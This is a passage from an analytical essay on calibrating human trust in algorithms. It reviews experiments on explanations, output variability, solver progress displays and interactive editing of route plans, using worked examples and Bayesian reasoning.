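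The two findings are compatible. Logg's participants generally had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people may trust an algorithm before they have any experience of it. Users may therefore trust a new planner too much in its first week and too little after its first needless detour, even though its quality has not changed. In the advice experiments, the label alone changed people's behaviour, so the change in trust can't have reflected the quality of the advice.

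Seeing errors doesn't reduce everyone's trust. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible answers from language models. Of the 187 who used such models, about two thirds remembered encountering such an answer. Asked how this had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight fall and 31% a large one. Some of the last group seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they read an example. Those who reported no change may include both people who were too trusting and people who already expected errors. The survey can't separate them because it didn't record how accurate the answers they had received were or what they did next.

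### The comparison with human experts

People who object that an algorithm is a black box usually assume that they understand the human alternative better. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge tested this assumption in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, with five preregistered experiments on 2,699 people. Participants overestimated how well they understood the way human doctors make decisions. Cadario and colleagues argue that this illusion adds to people's reluctance to use medical AI, along with the real difficulty of understanding an algorithm. In one comparison, participants rated their understanding at 5.31 out of 7 for a human provider and 4.20 for an algorithm. Their willingness to use each provider differed by about half as much, at 5.18 for the human and 4.61 for the algorithm.

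Andrea Bonezzi, Massimiliano Ostinelli and Johann Melzner (2022) found the same pattern with a standard psychological test in which people rate how well they understand something, try to explain it, and rate their understanding again. The rating usually drops, because the attempt shows them how little they know. It dropped further for human decisions than for algorithmic ones. Bonezzi and his colleagues suggest that people imagine how they would decide and assume another person does much the same, which is harder to assume about a machine.

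These experiments raise doubt about whether discomfort with hidden workings is a good reason to prefer a doctor to an algorithm. A patient may think she can follow the doctor's reasoning when she can't, just as colleagues may think they can follow the experienced dispatcher, whose hunches nobody can retrace. She may have other good reasons to prefer the doctor, who can answer questions, notice something unexpected and take responsibility, but greater transparency is a weak reason if it is an illusion. This doesn't make the algorithm more trustworthy, and a patient who sees both as black boxes still needs to know which is more often right.

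### How optimisation developers earn trust

Developers of optimisers have to win trust for programs that are opaque even to them. Lawless and colleagues interviewed 15 developers, who had about ten years' experience on average, in fields from health care to logistics. One called optimisation a "magical box". They judged their models mainly by looking at the results. Several relied on what the researchers call "sniff tests", reading through a plan to see whether it made sense, and one caught impossible pick-up and drop-off times this way. A few went further, including one who used a separate program to validate solutions.

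Developers took their clients through a similar process. They showed them a proposed plan, often using a small example or a familiar kind of picture, such as a sample timetable for a school administrator, and invited them to find fault with it. This often revealed missing rules. Developers also thought clients had to be involved throughout, and one warned that clients who are left behind "have zero trust in the model".

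In Lee and See's terms, this trust is based on performance and purpose. The client sees the output and has had a say in the program's aims, but isn't expected to follow the search. That seems a sensible response to hidden workings, but the interviews don't show that the trust was well placed. They record only the developers' view, and friendly meetings could also persuade a client to trust a poor model. A sniff test is also much better at catching an impossible plan than one that is 4% too long. One developer worried that people without training in optimisation would build models, get wrong answers and not know it.

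### When users see that outputs vary

Chatbots normally show one answer, so users can't see that another run might have produced a different one. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) reports a study in which 19 people, nearly all graduate students, saw answers from GPT-4 in three forms: a single answer, ten answers together, and ten answers with similar sentences highlighted in the same colour. Each participant considered one question in all three forms and filled in questionnaires about trust, workload and how human the system seemed.

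The form of the display had no statistically significant effect on responses to any of the questionnaires, but with 19 participants, only a large effect was likely to be detected. In interviews, participants interpreted variation between outputs differently. One, seeing several different answers to a logic puzzle, thought "it has no idea what it's talking about". Another took differing facts as a sign that the system knew a lot. A third, who had asked for advice on work-life balance, trusted ten suggestions more than a single one because there was bound to be something to agree with. Opposite reactions like these would tend to cancel out in an average trust score.

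Several participants treated agreement as evidence that an answer was correct, and one said there would be no need to check the main answer if it were always the same. The logic puzzle shows why this is risky. The task is to say which of Keira, Clarissa and Olive has an elder brother. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, while Olive has a sister. Keira is the eldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The answer can only be Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce begin by naming Keira.

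If the model names the right person a fifth of the time, the chance that at least six out of ten answers are right is about 0.6%. More answers would only make a user surer of the wrong one. The variation is still useful, because users can tell from it that the model's answer is unreliable, which they couldn't tell from a single answer.

Two of the eight answers that begin with Keira then argue that it must be Clarissa, so a careful reader could catch the error from a single answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how people react to such contradictions. In their experiment, 308 American adults answered hard factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, whose replies the researchers had written in advance. Three of its twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One reply said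 that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at about half.

Participants agreed with the wrong answer 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself. Over-reliance, as defined above, was therefore lower with contradictory explanations but still common.

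The comparison has two weaknesses. The contradictions arose naturally in three particular questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions. And none of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so nobody knows whether contradictions would also make people reject right answers. If they did so equally often, users would agree with the system less without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues did find that adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

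Schedules and forecasts can also be uncertain because the world may not turn out as predicted. Chen and colleagues studied this with 51 gig drivers, who use their own vehicles to carry passengers or food for platforms such as Uber and DoorDash. The drivers entered into a scheduling tool the hours they were free and either a limit on hours or a target for earnings. The tool estimated the earnings for each hour from past data, and an optimiser then picked the hours to work. The drivers used the tool in their real jobs for up to seven days, and 33 completed all seven.

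The researchers assigned each driver to one of four displays. The reference display gave a single estimate of the week's earnings. Another gave an estimate for each day. The ranged display added a pessimistic and an optimistic figure, from the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings. The hedged display showed the same ranges but described them as what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average, instead of what "you" would earn. The table gives the estimates from the researchers' statistical models:

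| Display | Trust before use (1–5) | Daily trust (1–5) | Reliance (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weekly estimate | 3.34 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Daily estimates | 3.63 | 3.08 | 0.60 |
| Ranges | 4.18 | 3.52 | 0.50 |
| Ranges with hedged wording | 3.37 | 2.77 | 0.59 |

Drivers who saw ranges started with significantly more trust than those who saw a single figure, although Chen and colleagues had expected ranges to lower trust by making the tool's possible errors visible. Hedged wording removed that advantage. The group with hedged wording reported the lowest daily trust of the four groups, though not significantly lower than the reference group. But it relied on the tool significantly more than the reference group did. A researcher with only the questionnaires would have concluded that the hedged display was the worst of the four.

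Part of this pattern may come from the way the study counted reliance. A driver scored 1 for a day if he planned to use the tool at least as much the next day and then completed the next day's survey, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who dropped out therefore counted as not relying on the tool, and far more drivers dropped out of some groups than others. Drivers who stopped trusting the single estimate may have left instead of staying to report low trust, which would have kept that group's trust score up while lowering its reliance score. Each group had only about a dozen drivers, so a few departures could change its scores substantially.

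The drivers' experience of the estimates predicted reliance better than their trust scores did. Among drivers with the same trust score, those who felt they had earned at least as much as the tool predicted were more likely to keep using it (0.63 against 0.41), while the trust score made no significant difference. This looks like learned trust, but the drivers learned about the estimates, which are only part of what the tool does. A tool designed to underestimate earnings would please more drivers without choosing better hours for them. To judge the choice of hours, a driver would need to know what the other hours would have paid, which a day's driving doesn't reveal.

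## Whether explanations make trust better founded

Telling users more about a system can change how much they trust it without making their trust any more accurate. For example, ranges of earnings won over gig drivers, and the same ranges with more cautious wording didn't. People who call for explainable systems hope that explanations will do better. Their argument usually goes roughly like this:

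1. An explanation helps the user understand how the system reached its output.
2. A user who understands this can tell when the output is wrong.
3. A user who can tell right outputs from wrong ones will follow the right ones and reject the wrong ones.
4. So explanations bring trust into line with how good the system is.

Explanations sometimes make trust better founded. A dispatcher who learns from an explanation that her route planner assumes empty roads can reject its rush-hour routes and keep using it at night. But an explanation may be too hard to understand, or may be clear and still not reveal an error. It may also reassure her so much that she stops looking for errors.

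### What a correlation with trust can show

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies. They searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024, found 1,305, and excluded those that didn't report the statistics they needed. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in trust that goes with differences in explainability:

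0.196² ≈ 0.038, or about 4%

Suppose half of a large group of users receive explanations and trust scores follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.196, a random user with an explanation would report more trust than a random user without one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. The correlation of 0.196 may be a little high, because researchers who find no relationship may be less likely to report a correlation.

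A correlation with trust says nothing about calibration, however large it is. Suppose that people who see no explanation give both a good planner and a poor one a trust score of 3 out of 5, and that two kinds of explanation change the scores as follows:

| | Trust in the good planner | Trust in the poor planner |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3 | 3 |
| Explanation X | 5 | 3 |
| Explanation Y | 3 | 5 |

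X helps people tell the planners apart, while Y leads them to trust the wrong one. Yet both have the same correlation with trust, about 0.58, so a meta-analysis of trust scores would count them as equally successful.

Atf and Lewis draw a related distinction between trust enforcement, which uses selected information to push people into trusting a system, and trust empowerment, which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide. Their definition of trust covers both, so the average of 0.196 combines them. To find out whether explanations improve calibration, researchers have to show people outputs of different quality and record which outputs they follow.

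### Tuning an egg cooker

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding good settings for a machine or process when nobody has a usable formula for the objective and each test is slow or expensive. It works in a loop:

1. The program tests a few settings and records the results.
2. It fits a surrogate model, which predicts the result of every untested setting and how uncertain each prediction is.
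3. It chooses the next setting to test, favouring settings with a good predicted result or high uncertainty.
4. It adds the new result to its data and returns to step 2.

Suppose the surrogate predicts a quality of 7 ± 1 for setting P and 6 ± 3 for setting Q. One common rule adds the uncertainty to the prediction. P then scores 8 and Q scores 9, so the program tests Q, even though it predicts a better result from P. An engineer who sees only the instruction to try Q could easily mistake Q for the setting the program predicts is best.

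Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, asked 213 people to tune a simulated egg cooker with the help of such a program. The cooking time depended on six settings, including the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude, and an egg was perfect if the time was between 4 minutes 20 seconds and 4 minutes 45 seconds. The program recommended a value for every setting, but some values were deliberately a little off. Participants had five tries at each egg and learned after each try whether it was undercooked or overcooked. They cooked three eggs with only the recommendation, then three different eggs with an explanation as well, which was a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text.

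Participants cooked 29% of the eggs perfectly without an explanation (185 of 639) and 54% with one (344 of 639). Their average score on a trust questionnaire, which runs from 19 to 95, rose from 58.6 to 61.2, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The format of the explanation made no significant difference to either result.

These explanations clearly helped people cook eggs, but there are several possible reasons for that. The unexplained eggs always came first, so everyone had more practice by the time the explanations appeared. The explanations also contained extra advice. For the ostrich egg, participants learned that they should leave three settings alone and put the yolk-to-white ratio between 0.6 and 0.7, the egg's temperature between 32 and 34 °C, and the yolk's temperature between 61 and 62 °C. The sliders allowed 0.4 to 1, 0 to 35 °C and 60 to 90 °C. The advice therefore narrowed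 the combinations of these three settings to a fraction

(0.1/0.6) × (2/35) × (1/30) ≈ 1/3,150

of the possible range. Anyone who gets a hint that good will do better, whether or not they understand where it came from. A fairer comparison would give one group the ranges alone and another group the same ranges with reasons for them.

Participants' agreement that they could understand the recommendations rose from 3.38 to 3.92 out of 5. But their score on the part of the trust questionnaire that covers understanding and predictability stayed at 3.3. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that success may have made people feel they understood the system.

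The researchers report no evidence of over-reliance, on the grounds that participants had tried values outside the suggested ranges in 44% of the successful cases. But every explanation was truthful, so nobody had the chance to rely on a bad one. The small rise in trust may well have been deserved, since a program that adds good tuning advice is more useful than one that doesn't. To show this, the experiment would also have needed a poor optimiser whose explanations sounded just as helpful.

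### Explanations of shift plans

Explanations made less difference to people who plan shifts for a living. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype with 16 people at a hospital, including 12 ward managers or assistant managers and four nurses. The prototype suggests changes to a shift plan, one shift at a time, to reduce staffing problems and broken rules. Each participant accepted or declined six suggestions without explanations and six with short ones, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

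In the interviews, 32 of the participants' 49 comments about the explanations were positive and four were negative. But the explanations made little difference to what people did. With explanations, they accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions and rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.75 out of 7, compared with 4.44 and 5.69 without. Neither difference is statistically significant, though a study of 16 people could have detected only a large effect. The researchers counted only how many suggestions people accepted, so the results don't show whether people chose the good ones.

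Participants wore eye-tracking glasses. The median share of viewing time spent on the shift plan was 71.2% without explanations and 63.5% with them, while the share spent on the suggestions and explanations rose from 18.8% to 23.7%. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that people substituted the explanations for their own checks. Part of the change is unavoidable, since extra text takes time to read, and the fall in the seconds spent on the plan was not statistically reliable. Still, a manager has to look at the plan to notice that a suggestion leaves a ward without an experienced nurse.

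Another part of the study shows how people can misread an accurate explanation. The program forecast how much care patients would need, and one version displayed a shaded band around the forecast that was wider on less certain days. Many participants looked for the top or bottom of the band and ignored its width. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed days and wrongly named ones, participants averaged about 0.95 when asked which days needed action, but between 0.28 and 0.50 when asked which days were most or least uncertain. A note on how to read the band was available, but it didn't solve the problem.

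The band lowered the planners' confidence from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7. Lower confidence can be the right response to an uncertain forecast, but the planners mostly couldn't tell which days were uncertain, so they couldn't limit their extra caution to those days.

### Contrastive explanations

People who dislike a plan tend to ask why they didn't get something else. Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, answer such questions by solving the problem again. In the packing problem, suppose the owner of item A asks why it isn't in the bag. The method adds a constraint that A must go in, then looks for a solution that is both good and as close as possible to the original. The result is A with B, worth 17. The explanation is that A would have to replace C, which would lower the total value by 2.

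Zehtabi and colleagues tested these explanations on 207 computer science students with four problems: packing a shared store, dividing up tasks, seating wedding guests and planning vehicle routes. Each student saw two or three solutions that were deliberately bad for them personally. They then received either the sentence "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated", a figure for how much worse the alternative would be overall, or a full account of what would change for everyone. The average ratings for the packing problem, out of 5, were:

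| | Satisfaction with the solution | Desire to complain |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | 1.52 | 4.32 |
| After the apology | 1.58 | 4.11 |
| After the overall figure | 2.20 | 3.79 |
| After the full account | 2.77 | 2.97 |

On all four problems, both contrastive explanations improved the ratings significantly more than the apology did, so the students were responding to the content of the explanations and not just to receiving one.

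All the solutions were optimal, so by the stated objective the students were right to become more accepting. The study doesn't show what would happen with a poor solution or a badly chosen objective. In those cases, a weaker desire to complain could do harm, because developers often learn about missing rules from complaints. Suppose item D is a compulsory first-aid kit, but nobody has given the program that rule. If the bag's owner asks why D isn't in the bag, the program can truthfully answer that including it would lower the total value by 2, and an owner who is satisfied with that answer will travel without the kit.

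A contrastive explanation of this kind could also expose a mistake by the optimiser, but only if the user happens to ask the right question. Suppose a heuristic has packed A with B, worth 17, and someone asks why C was left out. If an exact solver handles the second problem and puts quality first, it finds B with C, worth 19, which proves that the original plan was not the best. Someone who asks about D instead gets C with D, also worth 17, and learns nothing about the mistake.

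It is less clear how an explanation based on patterns could do this. Catalano and colleagues introduced partial solutions because a good answer may not help users understand the problem, and so may leave them with little confidence in the result. They later tested the method with users in *Evaluating a Novel Explainability Method for Metaheuristics via a User Study* (2025). But the best answer and a worse one can share a pattern, such as "C in, A out", which then gives users equal reason to be confident in either. To test calibration, researchers would have to show people both good and mediocre answers and see whether the patterns helped them choose.

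### Placebo explanations

People sometimes respond to the presence of a reason and pay little attention to its content. In a 1978 study by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, a researcher asked people at a photocopier to let him or her go first. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if told the researcher was in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds no information. With 20 pages, the figures were 24%, 42% and 24%, so the empty reason had no effect.

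Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea on software in 2019. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended meals with real explanations, empty ones or none. People trusted it about as much with empty explanations as with real ones, though with about ten people in each group the study could easily have missed a difference. By contrast, the apology had almost no effect on the students in the study by Zehtabi and colleagues. Like the people who faced a 20-page delay, these students had more reason to question the answer, because they had just received a bad deal.

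Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that their participants treated explanations partly as placebos. A manager can check a phrase like "reduction of overstaffing" by counting the nurses on that shift. If she doesn't, the phrase reassures her equally whether the suggestion is good or bad. Liu and colleagues likewise found that showing people a solver's progress could lead to over-trust.

### Understanding a model without catching its mistakes

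Experiments on learned models have tested more directly whether understanding helps people catch errors. In several preregistered experiments with a total of 3,800 participants, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple linear model. Some participants could see how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the result. The model used either two inputs or eight.

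Participants who could see how the two-input model worked were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow it more closely when that would have improved their estimates. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at correcting its large mistakes, for instance on an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted people from what was odd about the apartment.

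Explanations can also increase reliance without making people better at predicting what the model will do. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports a house-price experiment with 236 people. One group got no explanation, a second saw how important each input was, and the other two saw counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to a house that would lower its predicted price by a set amount. A point counterfactual might give a living area of 90 square metres, while an interval counterfactual might give a range from 85 to 95.

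In the first part, participants saw the model's prediction and any explanation, then estimated the real price. Only the group with intervals did significantly better than the group with no explanation, and Röber and colleagues take this as a gain in understanding of the model. In the second part, participants guessed what the model would predict, and no group did significantly better than any other. In the third, they chose whether to let the model estimate each price or do it themselves. The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group with no explanation did, but the difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house.

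Participants made that choice after seeing only the facts about the house, with no prediction or explanation for it, so they could not inspect the model's reasoning about that house. The intervals had therefore raised their general willingness to use the model. The model tended to make smaller errors than the participants, so using it more was probably sensible. Röber and colleagues note that a test of calibrated trust would have to vary the model's accuracy, which they did not do.

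If a study tests only one, fairly accurate system, almost any persuasive explanation can look beneficial. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, so that anyone who rejects the system's answer picks the other one, and an explanation makes people follow an additional 10% of the system's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. If the system is right on 80 questions out of 100, people follow 8 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones, for a net gain of 6 correct decisions. If it is right on only 40, they follow 4 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones, for a net loss of 2. The explanation hasn't helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones in either case.

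Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested a system about as accurate as the people it advised. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test. The system's advice improved their results. Explanations brought no further improvement over showing how confident the system was, but they made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct. Kim and colleagues found the same effect in their experiment with a fictional chatbot.

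A user's existing trust also affects how she uses new advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed 30 cases with advice from a simulated assistant. They made their own diagnosis first and could change it after seeing the advice. After each case they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant. Among cases where they initially disagreed with it, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

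Srinivasan and Thomason therefore varied the explanation according to the user's trust, giving reasons for the advice when trust was low and reasons it might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% in their studies, which also included lay people answering science questions. It is one of the more encouraging results for explanations, but it doesn't support the usual argument for them. The explanations corrected for too much or too little trust, and forced pauses also reduced over-reliance, so some of the benefit may have come from making people reconsider. The method also depends on knowing how much the user trusts the system. Participants reported this after every question, and attempts to estimate it from their behaviour weren't accurate enough.

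### Explanations compared with evidence

Showing people the evidence may be a better way to help them judge an answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check, each with a language model's verdict, a figure for the model's certainty and two documents they could open. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. The model judged this false, and one of the documents showed that the claim distorted a quotation. The full quotation said that a windmill on a good site could produce that much energy in three years or less.

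A third of the participants saw an explanation of the verdict, a third saw an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain, and the rest saw only a restatement of the verdict and the figure. They then chose between using the model's verdict and doing more research:

| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
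| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |

The difference in the last column, which measures how well people told right verdicts from wrong ones, was almost the same in all three groups. Participants reported using the documents in 67.8% of their decisions and the explanations in 51.8%. Those who trusted the model more tended to use its explanations more and the documents less. These correlations were small, but they mean that the people who most needed to check the model were somewhat less likely to do so.

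Explanations also reduced how much people read. Only 55% to 57% of participants with a real explanation opened every document, compared with 83% of those without one. Their decisions were equally good, so the explanations may have served as a summary. Some participants compared the explanation with the documents, and one spotted errors in the model's logic that way. But a summary can leave out the awkward part of a document, and only someone who opens the document will notice.

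The experiment made checking unusually easy. The documents were short and on the same screen, and the researchers told participants that the documents were reasonably reliable. In earlier studies that provided links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. Even in this experiment, some participants gave more credit to documents that contained statistics, though they did not know where the figures came from. In early trials, people had concentrated on the documents and ignored the model, so Warren and colleagues changed the task to make them consider its advice. The change was reasonable for a study of reliance on AI, but the early trials suggest that people with good evidence in front of them may not need the model's explanation very much.

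### When an explanation lets the user verify the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld reviewed this kind of research in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) and argued that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the system's answer. For example, finding the way out of a large maze is hard, but anyone can follow a line drawn through it and see whether it crosses a wall. A heat map on a medical scan shows which part of the image influenced the model, but the doctor still has to decide for herself whether that part contains a tumour, as she would without the heat map.

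Maze experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) fit this account. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check than to work out. On easy mazes, explanations made little difference because people could solve those without help.

Full verification has to cover the answer, the evidence for it, and any exceptions that would overturn it. Suppose a planner sends a van to the station before the school, with the explanation that the school's gates open at nine. The dispatcher can check the answer by confirming that the route meets every time window, and the evidence by ringing the school. But if today is a school holiday, the gates won't open, and the route will fail even though it passed both checks. If the planner's model has no information about holidays, she has to think of this exception herself. She is more likely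 to do so if the explanation mentions the gates than if it is only "optimal for the current constraints".

The thesis accounts for most of the results above. Participants in the egg study could test every piece of advice by cooking another egg. The fact-checkers could compare the verdict with documents, and they did about equally well with or without an explanation. The explanations given to Bansal's participants made the advice more convincing but often gave them no easy way to check whether it was right. The shift planners' behavior is harder for the thesis to explain, because "reduction of overstaffing" was easy to check, yet they apparently looked at the plan less. Being able to verify an answer helps only people who do so, and a convincing explanation can make them less likely to check.

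The word "only" is too strong for explanations in general, because a developer may use one to find and repair a badly written objective before anyone judges a schedule. But Fok and Weld are concerned with a person deciding whether to accept a particular piece of advice, and for that person the thesis seems largely right. The thesis also means that an explanation can be useful without describing how the system reached its answer. The line through the maze doesn't show how the program found the way out, but a person can check the line without knowing that.

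## Whether exploring alternatives makes trust better founded

A person can also test an answer by trying to improve on it. A dispatcher who doubts a route plan can move one customer to another van and see whether the total distance falls. If she tries several sensible changes and each one increases the total distance, she has some reason to accept the plan, even though she still doesn't know how the program found it.

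### Ways to explore

Interactive exploration, in which the user changes an output or its inputs and sees the effect at once, takes several forms:

| Form | In the packing problem |
|---|---|
| Edit the solution | Swap A for C in the pack AB, and see the value rise from 17 to 19 |
| Re-optimise after an edit | Insist on D, and let the solver choose the rest: C with D, worth 17 |
| Change the inputs | Raise the limit to 11 kg, and see A with C appear, worth 22 |
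| Compare a gallery of solutions | Look at BC, AB and CD side by side |
| Trade off objectives | Give up 2 in value to carry 9 kg instead of 10 |
| Question the system in a dialogue | Ask "why not A with C?" |

Editing is the most direct test of the optimiser, because the user may find a better answer than the program did. Changing the inputs shows how much the answer depends on figures that may be wrong. Trading off objectives is less a test than a way for the user to express a preference that the program had no data on.

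Liu, Dwyer and colleagues, in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactive Optimisation and Visual Analytics*, describe this kind of work as a problem-solving loop made up of two smaller loops. In the model-defining loop, an optimisation expert writes down the choices, constraints and objective. In the optimisation loop, the person who needs a plan generates candidates, ranks them, improves them by hand or steers the solver towards new ones. That person then takes a recommendation to whoever has to approve it, and an objection can send everyone back to the first step. *Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop* (2020) gives nine recommendations for designing such tools, including a gallery of alternative solutions. Its test of them, with ten people on vehicle routing, did not cover trust.

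Exploration is also useful when there is no answer to edit. Strahl, Hall and colleagues (2024) describe a prototype at Airbus that assigns teams of workers to tasks. If no assignment satisfies every constraint, the tool looks for a minimal conflict, which is a set of constraints that can't all be met, although the rest could be met if the planner dropped any one. In the packing problem, "take A", "take C" and "carry at most 10 kg" form a minimal conflict. The planner chooses which constraint to relax, and the tool tries again. The team had not yet tested the prototype with users.

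Users can steer some optimisers in ordinary language. Niwa, Koyama and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction*, added a language model to a Bayesian optimiser for web page design. The optimiser produces several candidate settings, and the language model picks the one that best fits the designer's request, such as larger text, and gives a reason. Designers felt more in control than when the optimiser made all the choices, but they could feel that way whether the suggestions were good or bad.

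### Watching a solver at work

In their review of trust in machines, Lee and See recommended that machines show intermediate results in a form operators can understand. Liu and colleagues tested this advice in the first of their two experiments, using problems that involved routing electricians to customers. They ran a real solver on each problem for up to 30 minutes and kept the best plan it found. They then simulated a "good solver", which returned that plan, and a "poor solver", which returned one 30% worse.

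The 28 participants, half of whom knew something about optimisation or vehicle routing, judged both solvers under two conditions. In one, they saw only the finished plan. In the other, they also saw an animation of the successive plans the solver had found, with a line chart of the distances. For each solver and condition, they rated the plans for four problems, then rated the solver itself on seven scales, including trust.

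Participants felt that they understood both solvers better when they could watch the progress. It made no significant difference to their trust in the good solver, which was already high. But they trusted the poor solver significantly more, and rated its plans more highly too:

| | Finished plan only | With progress |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the poor solver's plans at least as good as the good solver's | 2 of 28 | 6 of 28 |
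| Trusted the poor solver more than the good one | 5 of 28 | 13 of 28 |

At least seven of the 13 people in the last row must have rated the poor solver's plans as worse and still trusted it more. Expertise gave little protection, since six of the 13 were experts.

The chart is almost worthless as a test of the solver. The solver reported a plan only when it beat the previous one, so the line could only go down, however bad the final plan was. One participant described the line as "clearly dropping down" and took this as proof that the solver was working properly, but a poor solver can improve steadily from a terrible plan to a mediocre one. The researchers had also scaled the charts so that both solvers' lines fell at a similar angle, because people in a pilot test had judged solvers by the slope. A chart that compared the distance with a known lower limit would have been far more informative.

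### Changing the routes

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues divided 30 people into three groups of ten. The first group could only inspect the plans. The second could drag customers to a different place in the order or to a different electrician. The new distance appeared immediately, and a chart recorded every plan they had tried, with infeasible ones in red. The third group could do all this and also press a button that put one electrician's customers in the best possible order.

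Everyone judged three simulated solvers: the good one, a medium one whose plans were 15% worse, and a poor one whose plans were 30% worse. Each solver supplied plans for six problems, with up to five minutes for each. People who could edit the plans found improvements at these rates:

| Solver | Improved by hand | Improved with the button available |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 of 6 | 1 in the whole group |
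| Medium | 2.4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Poor | 3.6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

All three groups trusted the poor solver least, but the good solver was harder to distinguish from the medium one. Among the people who could only look, average trust in those two did not differ significantly, and five of the ten trusted the medium solver more. Both groups that could edit trusted the good solver significantly more than the medium one, and nobody in the group with the button trusted the medium solver most. That group also trusted the good solver more, and the medium solver less, than the people who could only look did.

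People didn't need to find the best plan to learn this. In the group with the button, the improvements shortened the medium solver's plans by 7.7% on average and the poor solver's by 10.5%. If those averages apply to typical plans, the results were still about

1.15 × (1 − 0.077) ≈ 1.06 and 1.30 × (1 − 0.105) ≈ 1.16

times as long as the good solver's. A participant who had shortened a plan by 10% knew that the solver had missed something, even though an even better plan existed.

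Some of the effect came from the button itself. It was grey unless it could shorten that electrician's route, so an active button revealed a fault before the participant had tried anything. The group that edited by hand had no such help and still told all three solvers apart. However, its trust in each solver did not differ significantly from that of the people who could only look, so the evidence for purely manual editing is weaker.

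In the second experiment, trust became more accurate, but editing had no significant effect on how well participants thought they understood the solvers. The animation in the first experiment had improved participants' sense of understanding but made their trust less accurate.

### Why a failed attempt is evidence

Liu and colleagues explain the result by saying that trust rises when users can't improve a plan and falls when they can. One participant put it this way: "Verifying makes you confident. Confidence leads to trust." For this to produce accurate trust, three things have to be true:

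1. The user can think of changes that would improve a poor plan.
2. She can tell whether a change has made the plan better.
3. She treats a failure to improve the plan as evidence that the solver is good, and a success as evidence that it is not.

Bayes' rule shows how much a failure should count. It says to multiply the initial probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a user doesn't know which of the three solvers she has and gives each a chance of one third. From the results for editing by hand, the probability that she fails to improve a plan is 1 for the good solver, 1 − 2.4/6 = 0.6 for the medium one and 1 − 3.6/6 = 0.4 for the poor one. The equal starting chances cancel out, so after one failure the probability that the solver is good is

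1 / (1 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.50

If she fails on three plans, and the attempts are independent, it is

1 / (1 + 0.6³ + 0.4³) = 1 / 1.28 ≈ 0.78

After six failures, the probability that the solver is the good one would be about 95%. A single success would be strong evidence against that. On these figures it would rule out the good solver altogether, but a rate of exactly zero from ten people shouldn't be taken literally. The group with the button improved one of the good solver's plans by 3.8%, so not all of its plans were optimal.

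Better tools make failure more informative. With the button available, the chances of failure in the three cases were about 59/60, 1/2 and 1/6. If the cases were equally likely at the start, the probability of the first rises to 60% after one failure and 88% after three.

The same rule explains what went wrong in the first experiment. Both the good solver and the poor one were certain to produce a falling line. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases should not change the probabilities, but participants counted the line in the poor solver's favour.

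### Where the inference breaks down

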